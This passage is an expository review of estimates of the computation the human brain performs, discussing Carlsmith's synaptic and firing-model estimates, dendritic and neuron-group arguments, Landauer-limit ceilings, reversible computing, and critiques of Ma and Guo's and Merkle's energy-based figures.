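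An experimenter can intervene on a part and see whether behaviour changes. Such a change is the most direct evidence that the part has an effect, but the effect may have nothing to do with computation. For example, a brain stops working without blood, but most experts think blood supports information processing only by delivering energy and removing waste.

Finding no effect is also hard to interpret. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crustacean stomach circuit. Very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced similar rhythms, so a model can reproduce the rhythm without copying any one animal's values. But Marder says that the circuit's biophysics also helps it change smoothly between modes, which most computational models can't reproduce. Somebody who tested only the steady rhythm would conclude that the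 biophysical details were unnecessary.

The same problem applies to whole regions. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80 percent of the brain's total. A very small number of people don't have one. Some of them reportedly have little or no intellectual impairment, but others have severe cognitive impairments, and many have trouble controlling their movements. Carlsmith keeps the cerebellum in his estimate because the brain's tasks include some that need precise movement, such as neurosurgery and calligraphy. The cerebellum accounts for only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and less than 10 percent of its energy use, so excluding it might lower the estimate of the brain's computation by much less than 80 percent.

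If a model without a certain part predicts a neuron's behaviour as well as a model with it, the part is probably unnecessary. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues applied this test to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. A simple network with one layer explained 82 percent of the variation in the detailed model's output, and adding a second layer to represent the dendrites raised this to 94 percent. The dendrites therefore mattered, but a very simple version of them captured most of their effect.

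Simple models often predict the spikes of real cells less accurately than those of detailed models. In 2005 Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner used a simple model to predict 96 percent of a detailed model's spikes correctly to within two milliseconds. When Richard Naud and colleagues predicted the spikes of real neurons in a dish in 2014, their average score for matching spike times was 50 percent, or 72 percent after allowing for how much the cells varied between repeats of the same input. The two results are only loosely comparable because the experiments used different models and inputs, but success at imitating a detailed model can't show that the detailed model is right.

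It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict a lot about human conversation, such as its volume and who speaks when, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. The relevant standard is whether the model neuron could perform the real neuron's function, but for most neurons nobody knows what that function is. Experimenters also have no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a full pattern of input across its synapses. And a poor prediction doesn't prove that a model needs more FLOPs, because it may just be the wrong model.

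### Building the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷

Carlsmith applies this kind of evidence to three processes: passing signals across synapses, deciding when to fire, and learning.

Carlsmith's estimate for synapses depends on how often neurons fire. Some can fire more than 100 times per second, and many older estimates use an average of about 100. Recordings from living animals usually find rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and may overstate the average because they tend to miss quiet cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even with assumptions chosen to lower the energy needed per spike, he got 0.94. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, which gives the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second above. He considers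 ten spikes per second possible, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

Carlsmith's low estimate allows one FLOP each time a spike arrives at a synapse. The model adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, with no multiplication needed because a spike is either there or not. The arithmetic can also be fairly imprecise. One study found that synapses store at least 4.7 bits each, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic is enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP.

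In a real synapse, a spike sometimes releases no neurotransmitter. When it does release some, the channels on the other side open and close over time instead of changing the voltage in one jump. Carlsmith thinks a model can imitate the randomness with little computation by drawing from a simple probability distribution, although Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told him that the brain might control the randomness in more complicated ways. For the opening and closing of channels, Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per event in a 2010 estimate. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOPs covers this and leaves some room for other things the simple model omits.

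To decide when a neuron fires, a model has to combine all its inputs. Carlsmith compares several ways of doing so:

| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simple unit in many AI networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks currents through several types of channel | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |

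Firing decisions add a lot of computation even though there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. This is because these models update each neuron 100 to 10,000 times per second, whether or not it fires, while a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith stops at the Hodgkin-Huxley model because he thinks it already includes more detail than the brain's tasks require. Many computational neuroscientists seem to agree, although he found no consensus.

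Learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain does it. Under the simplest rules, a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI networks, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error, and roughly doubles the network's computation. In a 2016 model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, so new memories are less likely to overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. He allows up to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, but thinks the true figure could be below one because many of the changes are slow.

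He adds no computation for the brain's other signals. Hormone-like molecules called neuropeptides affect behaviour, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them, and they act on groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so including them would only double the total if each took as much computation to model as a neuron. Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to justify leaving out. They pass signals continuously, so a model might have to update them at every timestep, and even if they were 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses, they could need as many updates in total.

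| Process | Number of operations | FLOPs each | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Firing decisions | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ neuron updates per second | 1 to 120 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second | below 1 to 100 | below 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

Adding the rows would give about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith rounds to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because the inputs are rough. He says he started from one FLOP per synaptic event and then noticed that an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover most of the complications. The matching rows are therefore not three separate results that agree, and the width of the range partly reflects how much room he chose to leave.

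Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a mouse brain provides a rough check. A human has about 1,400 times as many neurons as a mouse, which has around 70 million. Scaling by neuron count alone gives 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human brain, around the top of Carlsmith's range.

### Paying for every event or every timestep

Carlsmith's low figures depend on counting no FLOPs for a synapse between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every timestep. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 1,000 timesteps per second and one FLOP per update, the total is 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and even the lower figure matches the top of his range. At 100 FLOPs per update, the total is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

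If nothing relevant happens at a synapse between spikes, a better program can skip most of this computation. A large simulation by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues in 2009 updated neurons at every timestep but synapses only when spikes arrived. But if chemical changes between spikes affect what a synapse learns, a model may have to track them. Benna and Fusi's extra variables could be an example of such changes.

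Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith's project, argued that dendrites can't add much computation because they branch like a tree. In a model without dendrites, a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds them up, which takes 1,000 FLOPs. It then applies a nonlinear function such as a threshold, which we can generously count as 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, and each branch applies its own nonlinear function before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises to only 1,120. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would be about 11 times the total without dendrites.

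The argument that dendrites add little computation assumes that the model processes all 1,000 inputs at every timestep. If it processes an input only when a spike arrives, and each synapse receives one spike per second, then on average one spike arrives per millisecond, and adding it takes one FLOP. Recalculating 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOPs each, takes 1,000 FLOPs. Ignoring dendrites while counting synaptic operations only for spikes can therefore make the total 100 to 1,000 times too low.

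A model might not need to recalculate everything at every timestep. Paul Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over several timesteps and then working out all the spikes it would have fired in that period. Sarpeshkar seems to go further and counts the computation for a firing decision only when the neuron fires. Carlsmith treats both as possibilities, and neither is an established way to reproduce what a neuron does.

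### A seven-layer network for one neuron

The best evidence in Carlsmith's report for a much higher figure comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They asked how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one cortical neuron. Nobody can record all of a real neuron's inputs, so they used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from the cortex's fifth layer. They fed random patterns of spikes into the model's synapses and trained networks to predict its voltage and when it would spike, to the millisecond.

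The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. A channel is a set of units that apply the same calculation at different times. The network explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. When comparing a moment when the neuron fired with one when it didn't, it rated a spike as more likely in the firing moment about 99 percent of the time.

Carlsmith calculates that the network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond of activity. Each step is two FLOPs, so the network needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than 10,000 times the top of his range. Including learning would raise the total further.

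Beniaguev and colleagues also found that most of the difficulty of imitating the detailed model came from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, whose current depends on the neuron's voltage and lasts a relatively long time. When they removed that current from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate what remained.

There are several reasons to doubt that this evidence shows the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, think a smaller one is likely to work, and released their data so that others could look for one. They also trained the network to predict voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain's tasks may not require that precision.

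The detailed model takes even more computation. An earlier version of the study reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster, and Carlsmith uses this figure to estimate, very loosely, that running the detailed model for every neuron would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Using the network instead therefore reduced the computation by about three orders of magnitude with little loss of accuracy, and nothing suggests that further simplification is impossible.

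Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a neuron has the abilities of a seven-layer network by teaching a single living neuron a task that such a network can do, for example classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a lot. Christiano was very sceptical that the test would work. Carlsmith adds that needing a powerful system to predict something doesn't make the thing itself equally capable. For example, a hurricane can't do everything that the supercomputers used to predict it can.

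### Who has to prove what

Experts can agree on all of this evidence and still choose very different figures. Carlsmith counts Markus Meister, who studies the retina at Caltech, among those who start from simple models. Meister accepts that the brain could in theory rely on complex chemical computations, but this approach leaves them out unless there is a good reason to include them. Artificial neural networks offer some support for the approach, since they perform complex tasks with very simple units, and engineers can often swap one nonlinear function for another without much effect.

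Stephen Larson, a co-founder of the OpenWorm project to simulate *C. elegans*, thinks estimators should focus on the worst case as long as nobody knows how much simplification is possible. He also warns that the successes of simple models may be a biased sample, because such models may be unable to capture what they have missed so far. OpenWorm had no model that captured even half of the worm's behaviour. Carlsmith replies that a shortage of FLOP/s doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to modelling the worm, and that researchers may have done better with the senses and muscles simply because the inputs and outputs of those systems are easier to measure.

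The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argues that learning may involve more complexity because, to improve a synapse, the brain has to work out how that synapse contributed to the result. He thinks this probably involves many factors spread across the cell. He also suggests that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. It has considerably more channels than synapses, so a model that had to update each channel would need correspondingly more computing power. Current techniques are very bad at measuring such changes, which Kording says is why neuroscientists give them little attention. The lack of evidence for channel learning is therefore only weak evidence against it.

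Meister's and Larson's starting points partly answer different questions. A worst case suits an upper bound, while a best estimate should weight each possibility by the evidence for it. As Carlsmith puts it, being unable to rule something out doesn't make it the best guess. Kording's argument is different because, if he is right, the best estimate should rise too.

The number of possible reasons the estimate is too low also matters less than it seems. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 41 percent if they are independent, but only 10 percent if they are all right or all wrong together. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between, since a brain that does complicated chemistry at its synapses is more likely to do complicated processing in its dendrites too.

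### Groups of neurons

Neurons and synapses may also be too small a unit. Meister suggests that the brain uses many neurons to represent the same variable because a single neuron is too noisy to do it reliably. Computer chips don't have this problem, so a model could store the variable once. Recordings give some support to this idea. In 2017 Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar reported that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons mostly varies along about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers can describe most of its activity at any moment.

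A rough calculation shows how much computation this might save. If ten variables could replace each group of 1,000 neurons, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would become 10⁹ variables. Updating them 1,000 times per second would take 10¹² updates per second. If each update combined ten other variables, at two FLOPs each, the total would be 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If each combined 1,000, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is no lower than many estimates based on individual synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of neuron groups, the coarsest level for which they give a figure, also needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

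The ten dimensions may partly reflect what the animals were doing. Laboratory tasks are usually very simple, such as choosing between two options, and a brain writing software might use many more dimensions. A description of a network's current activity also leaves out what its synapses have stored for other occasions. Carlsmith thinks that grouping neurons could greatly reduce the estimate, and says it would be at the top of his list for further investigation.

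## Using the brain's power and the Landauer limit to set a ceiling

An estimate based on the brain's power use doesn't require deciding whether a model should track proteins, synapses or groups of neurons. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit gives the largest number of bits the brain could erase per second, about 7 × 10²¹. The experts Carlsmith asked about this figure accept it, at least as a rough limit, but they disagree more about whether it also limits the FLOP/s needed to do what the brain does.

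### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. His argument rests on entropy, the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, uses a gas as an example. If the gas has no energy, all its molecules lie on the floor. As it gains energy, the molecules bounce around and can be arranged in many more ways, so the entropy rises. Temperature measures how much energy it takes to raise the entropy by one unit.

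Erasing a memory cell means setting it to 0, whatever it held before. If the cell was equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, two possible states become one, and its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The total entropy of the cell and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means the cell must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Physicists call this minimum the Landauer limit.

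The brain can't escape the limit by storing entropy internally. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, points out in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the brain has only a finite capacity to absorb entropy and never stops processing. It must eventually expel the entropy through the blood and the skull, so the limit depends on their temperature, however cold the air is. Cooling the head from body temperature, 310 kelvin, to 290 kelvin would raise the number of erasures per joule by only 7 percent.

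### How many bits 20 watts can erase

At 310 kelvin, kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, which gives:

20 joules per second ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit) = 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gets 1.6 × 10²² operations per second from the same 20 watts. He puts the Landauer limit at body temperature at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half the value above. The most likely explanation is that he used the base-10 logarithm of two instead of the natural logarithm, since kT times the base-10 logarithm is 1.29 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing his total among 10¹¹ neurons with 8,000 synapses each, he gets 20 million operations per second per synapse. The correct limit gives about 8 million.

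Sandberg goes on to compare the limit with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, the most detailed neuron model in Carlsmith's range. Running it at every synapse would take 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. He finds that this is only about 17 times below the limit and concludes that synapses are fairly efficient. On the corrected figure it is 7 times below, so if each FLOP erased 8 bits, the brain wouldn't have enough power to do that much arithmetic. But the comparison applies to real synapses only if they do the work of a Hodgkin-Huxley model, and Sandberg notes that the simpler Izhikevich model might be enough, with about a hundredth of the computation.

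Real devices always give off more heat than the Landauer limit. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) notes that any erasure completed in a finite time gives off more than kT ln 2. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The cells did not reach the limit even when the erasure had effectively unlimited time, because they start out of equilibrium. These findings imply that the brain erases fewer than 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second, but neither paper gives a lower figure for the brain.

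The number of erasures could also be higher because predictable bits can take less energy to erase. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that Landauer's formula covers a special case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. In the general version, the minimum energy is kT times the drop in entropy. Suppose a memory cell records whether a neuron fired during a particular millisecond, and the neuron fires once per second. The cell holds a 1 only once in a thousand times, so its entropy is about 0.011 bits, and erasing it takes, in principle, about 1 percent of kT ln 2. The ceiling therefore applies to bits of information, and a brain whose neurons are mostly silent could reset many more physical cells than that.

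Wolpert has other reservations. Landauer's principle concerns the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, whereas the brain's entropy stays roughly the same while it constantly receives new inputs and performs many computations at once. Its signals are also correlated over long distances. Wolpert says a rigorous calculation would need a large research project. He accepts the simple calculation as a first attempt, good enough for a popular science journal but not for a physics journal.

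### From erasures to FLOP/s

To turn bits into FLOP/s, an estimator has to decide how many bits a FLOP erases.

| Assumption | Bits erased per FLOP | Ceiling in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Each FLOP erases one bit | 1 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| An 8-bit operation erases 8 bits | 8 | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| An 8-bit digital multiplier erases 8n² bits, where n is the number of bits | 512 | 10¹⁹ |

One bit per FLOP is a cautious choice, because a FLOP consists of many simpler logic operations and most of these lose information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. Riedel suggests counting logic operations instead of FLOPs because they are more directly connected to erasures.

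The assumption of 8 bits comes from comparing an operation's inputs with its output. An operation that combines two unpredictable 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result loses 8 bits, whether a chip or a cell performs it. The figure of 8n² comes from a 2011 study of digital multipliers by Hänninen and colleagues. A circuit that does long multiplication has to combine about n² one-bit products, and it discards bits along the way. A neuron that combines voltages directly has no such circuit, so 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is better understood as the most that a perfectly efficient digital multiplier could do with 20 watts, and it is a weak basis for a ceiling on the brain.

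Even the loosest ceiling, if it held, would rule out simulating every molecule, which takes 10⁴³ FLOP/s, and running a detailed model of every neuron, which Carlsmith roughly estimates at 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The seven-layer network that imitates a single cortical neuron needs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s when scaled up to the whole brain. That is below the ceiling if a FLOP erases one bit and above it if a FLOP erases eight.

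### Computing without erasing

No law of physics guarantees that a system can be imitated with at most one FLOP for each bit it erases. A bucket of water left alone at room temperature uses no power and erases nothing, yet simulating its atoms takes more than 10⁴³ FLOP/s. A ceiling based on energy can therefore apply to the brain only if the brain activity that matters is computation that a digital computer can reproduce without much extra work. Riedel endorses the ceiling explicitly on this condition. He thinks there is a small probability that the condition is false, and would find it fairly shocking if it were.

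A computation doesn't have to erase anything at each step, either. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out its input from its output. Computer scientists call such an operation reversible, and any computation can be built from reversible operations. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies the final answer to separate memory, and then runs its steps backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. According to Riedel, a method that Charles Bennett published in 1989 does this for large computations and makes them at most two or three times slower.

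Reversible computing could greatly reduce the number of bits a computer has to erase. Factoring RSA-240 took 900 processor-years of work. A perfect reversible computer doing the same work would have to erase only the number and its factors, about 1,600 bits, before starting on another number.

Wolpert argues that reversible computing doesn't get around the Landauer limit for a machine that will be reused, because erasing the old input and everything stored along the way would cancel the energy savings. Riedel is sceptical of this kind of objection, because in most interesting computations the intermediate results take up far more memory than the input and output. Running the steps backwards clears the intermediate results without the energy needed to erase them, so Wolpert's objection seems strongest for computations with few steps relative to the size of their inputs.

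In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Christiano gives an example closer to the brain, in which proteins directly multiply a list of numbers by a large matrix, replacing each number with a weighted sum of all of them. To avoid erasing anything, the multiplication would have to be reversible, as a rotation is. Such matrices are just as useful for deep learning as any others. With a list of 1,000 numbers, each multiplication would do the work of about two million FLOPs without erasing a bit. Christiano therefore doesn't think the energy needed to erase bits can, by itself, limit the FLOP/s needed to do what the brain does.

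Newer work in physics supports him on this. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, describes a neural network as an elastic structure that settles into one resting position for each input. If the input changes slowly enough, running the network takes no net energy. At its fastest working speed, the minimum energy depends on the width of its widest layer, not the number of multiplications. For a language model with 65 billion parameters, this minimum is about five orders of magnitude below the energy needed to erase 16 bits for every operation.

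That is very roughly 10,000 operations for each kT ln 2 of heat. A brain that used all its 20 watts this way could do the equivalent of nearly 10²⁶ FLOP/s, far above the ceiling. However, Tkachenko's figures are for an ideal device and leave out control, measurement and error correction. He tested them only in simulations of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He also excludes networks that depend on forces no energy landscape can describe. Spiking neurons, which constantly use energy to restore the ion concentrations that drive them, are probably among them.

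### Why the brain probably obeys the ceiling anyway

The brain could exceed the ceiling only by doing many useful operations for each bit it erases. Riedel thinks this very unlikely, partly because of the kind of problem the brain solves. If a rock is flying at your head, trillions of photons carry information about where it is, and your brain has to discard most of that information to choose between dodging left and dodging right. Riedel also observes that the software people write to achieve their goals is full of irreversible steps. Kaplan has a similar intuition that computing systems erase about one bit per operation, since they don't usually do a long series of complicated things with one bit before erasing it. He can imagine that reversible processing of something like an image would raise the computing power required by a small factor.

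These arguments from the brain's algorithms are suggestive at best. Although the brain discards most of what reaches the eye, it could still perform many operations on each bit first. The evidence from software is also weak, because programmers have had no reason to avoid erasures. Riedel points out that conventional computers use thousands of kT per operation, so switching to reversible logic would save almost no energy. Christiano doesn't regard irreversible operations as the natural default, and says the brain might well have evolved to rely on reversible parts from the start if they had been available.

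A better argument is based on how neurons physically work. A wasteful machine gives off heat even when its computation erases nothing. If every operation in the brain gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, then the brain's 20 watts limits the number of operations per second as well as the number of erasures.

Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that neurons probably aren't even close to being efficient enough to avoid the Landauer limit by computing reversibly. A cell produces waste heat when it makes its signal strong enough to stand out from thermal noise, and he thinks basically all of the brain's processes work this way. Many of them also depend on diffusion. For instance, neurotransmitters spread across the gap at a synapse, which increases entropy and so can't be thermodynamically reversible. To compute reversibly, a neuron would need a very specialised component in a specially prepared environment,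 and Kaplan doubts that it could keep this running for long.

Christiano explains that such a component is very hard to build because a reversible computer can't spend energy to force its parts into the states it needs, as an ordinary computer can. Its computation has to work with whatever states the parts happen to be in, so any stray motion that could influence the result becomes a problem. He expects physicists, chemists and computer engineers to generally think it extremely unlikely that the brain does more than one useful FLOP per bit it erases. If it did, it would be far more impressive than any other biological machinery he knows of. He therefore accepts the ceiling, though he doesn't think Landauer's principle alone can establish it.

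Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, accepts the limit on erasures but is reluctant to say how much computing it would take to match the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he explains that too little is known about which of the brain's processes matter for thinking. Some of them might be close to reversible, such as chemical reactions near equilibrium that keep conditions in a cell stable, or gradual changes involved in learning. Each step could give off less than kT of heat, in which case a count based on the Landauer limit would miss it. Frank knows of no evidence that either shows such processes matter or rules them out.

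Frank's dissent is mild, though. Engineers who work on reversible computing try to exploit inertia, for example by sending magnetic pulses through superconducting circuits. The brain can't do this because it relies on diffusion, and Frank sees no sign of anything comparable in biology. He considers it reasonable to assume, as a first approximation, that any reversible effects would add little to the computation. He leans weakly towards thinking that a digital model of cognition could leave them out, but he isn't confident.

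Carlsmith thinks that the FLOP/s required are unlikely to exceed the ceiling, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive. He relies partly on arguments that don't depend directly on Landauer's principle, and partly on his other methods, which give lower numbers. His caution seems right, because the principle limits erasures, and converting erasures to FLOP/s depends on a judgement about how wasteful neurons are. If someone discovered a nearly reversible process in the brain that did a lot of useful computation, the ceiling would no longer hold.

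Until then, the argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the brain needs far more than 10²² FLOP/s, as Wolpert says. Kaplan finds it useful against the views that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes and that matching the brain would take as much computing power as a very detailed biophysical simulation.

### How far below the ceiling the brain may be

Kaplan also thinks the brain's actual computation is almost certainly many orders of magnitude below the ceiling. He compares using this ceiling to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election.

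Most of the brain's heat comes from processes that have nothing to do with computing, such as maintaining cells. Processes that do carry information can be very inefficient, such as the chemical gradients Riedel mentions, which use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. The most efficient biological example in these conversations is the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, which operates at about 100 times the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's notes. If the whole brain were that efficient and did nothing but compute, it could erase about 7 × 10¹⁹ bits per second. Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, although he says he doesn't know.

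The brain could be near the ceiling only if neurons did a huge amount of hidden computation inside themselves. Kaplan finds this implausible on evolutionary grounds. Neurons don't differ much between species, so the same hidden computation would presumably have to happen in simple animals with very few neurons, and anyone who believes in it needs to explain when it evolved.

One way to estimate how much information the brain loses is to study how traces of past states disappear in a network of neurons. Sandberg describes a 2010 calculation by Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf, who used theta neurons, a simple mathematical model of a spiking cell. If an observer knows the network's state only approximately, small errors can grow until the observer loses track of it. Each time the range of possible states doubles, the observer loses one bit of information. Monteforte and Wolf found a loss of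 roughly one bit per neuron per spike.

Sandberg suggests that each spike may amount to one irreversible yes-or-no decision, and thinks this is perhaps not too unreasonable. If so, 10¹¹ neurons that each fire once per second would lose 10¹¹ bits per second. The ceiling is almost 70 billion times higher than that. At the Landauer limit, losing 10¹¹ bits per second takes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts.

Monteforte and Wolf's count does not show that 10¹¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. If each synapse receives one spike per second, even the simplest model, with one FLOP per synaptic event, would need 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs for each bit they count. Their figure describes how a simple model network loses information about its state and leaves out what happens inside real cells. Sandberg himself calls the resulting lower limit on the brain's power very weak.

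### The claim that the brain is 79 percent efficient

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, comes to almost the opposite conclusion, that evolution has brought the brain close to the physical limit. Ma and Guo calculate that the brain needs at least 2.37 watts for computing. They estimate that it spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, which makes it 79 percent efficient.

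The 2.37 watts is the product of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 128 erased bits per FLOP, and kT ln 2. The multiplication is correct, but the FLOP/s figure rests on an estimate of the brain's memory. Ma and Guo put that memory at 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes and assume that the brain goes through all of it every 50 milliseconds. They count one FLOP for every three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output.

Their memory estimate is extremely high because they assume that a neuron can distinguish times as short as the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they describe as the physical limit. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and they guess that real neurons have a resolution between an attosecond and a picosecond (10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹² seconds), which is at least 25 orders of magnitude coarser than the Planck time. Christiano estimates that a spike carries about 10 bits if its timing matters to the millisecond and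 about 20 if it matters to the microsecond. By the same reasoning, a spike whose timing mattered to the Planck time would carry 144 bits.

Ma and Guo then assume that the brain's neurons form groups of five, which combine into larger groups over four levels, with each level adding new patterns the brain can store. Without these levels, their method gives a "conservative" memory of 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, about 900 times less than with them. The table below applies the rest of their calculation to both figures and to the minimum of 4.7 bits per synapse found in one study of real synapses. All three rows use Ma and Guo's total of 4.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses.

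| Memory estimate | Bits per synapse | FLOP/s | Minimum power | 3 watts as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck-time precision and four levels of groups | 139,000 | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 watts | 1.3 |
| Planck-time precision and separate small groups | 153 | 6.9 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0026 watts | 1,150 |
| Measured minimum per synapse | 4.7 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.00008 watts | 37,500 |

The claim of near-perfect efficiency therefore depends on each synapse storing about 139,000 bits. With Ma and Guo's own conservative estimate, the efficiency falls from 79 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

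The Landauer limit could have contradicted Ma and Guo's estimates of the brain's memory and computing power only if the calculated minimum power had exceeded 3 watts. With 128 erased bits per FLOP, any estimate below about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s keeps that minimum under 3 watts. Ma and Guo say that their minimum of 2.37 watts supports their estimates because it is close to 3 watts, but an estimate a million times smaller would also have been consistent with the limit.

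## Counting the operations the brain's energy pays for

An estimator can get a lower ceiling than the Landauer limit by dividing the brain's power by the energy a real biological operation takes, such as carrying a spike along an axon or passing it across a synapse. The best-known calculations of this kind allow about 10¹⁵ operations per second, several million times fewer than the Landauer limit.

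### How far the brain's spikes can travel

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) measured the brain's work by the distance its spikes travel. Many axons have a fatty sheath called myelin. The sheath has gaps, called nodes of Ranvier, about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from each node to the next. Merkle treated one jump as one operation and calculated its energy from the charge on the membrane.

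A membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, and a capacitor with capacitance C at voltage V holds ½CV² joules. One square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of about one microfarad, so a small node of 30 square micrometres has 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads. The stretch of axon before the next node is 500 times longer than the node, but myelin lowers its capacitance per unit of area about 250 times, so it adds only twice as much as the node itself. The total is 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads. The voltage is about 0.11 volts, of which 0.06 is the resting voltage and 0.05 the equivalent push from the difference in sodium concentration. The energy of one jump is therefore:

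½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³ farads) × (0.11 volts)² = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

Merkle put the brain's power consumption at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because much of that power doesn't go to useful computing. Ten watts is enough for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

Merkle then converted jumps into synaptic events. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so the signal passes at most 100 synapses. It probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps are about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic events. He combined this with two other estimates and concluded that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

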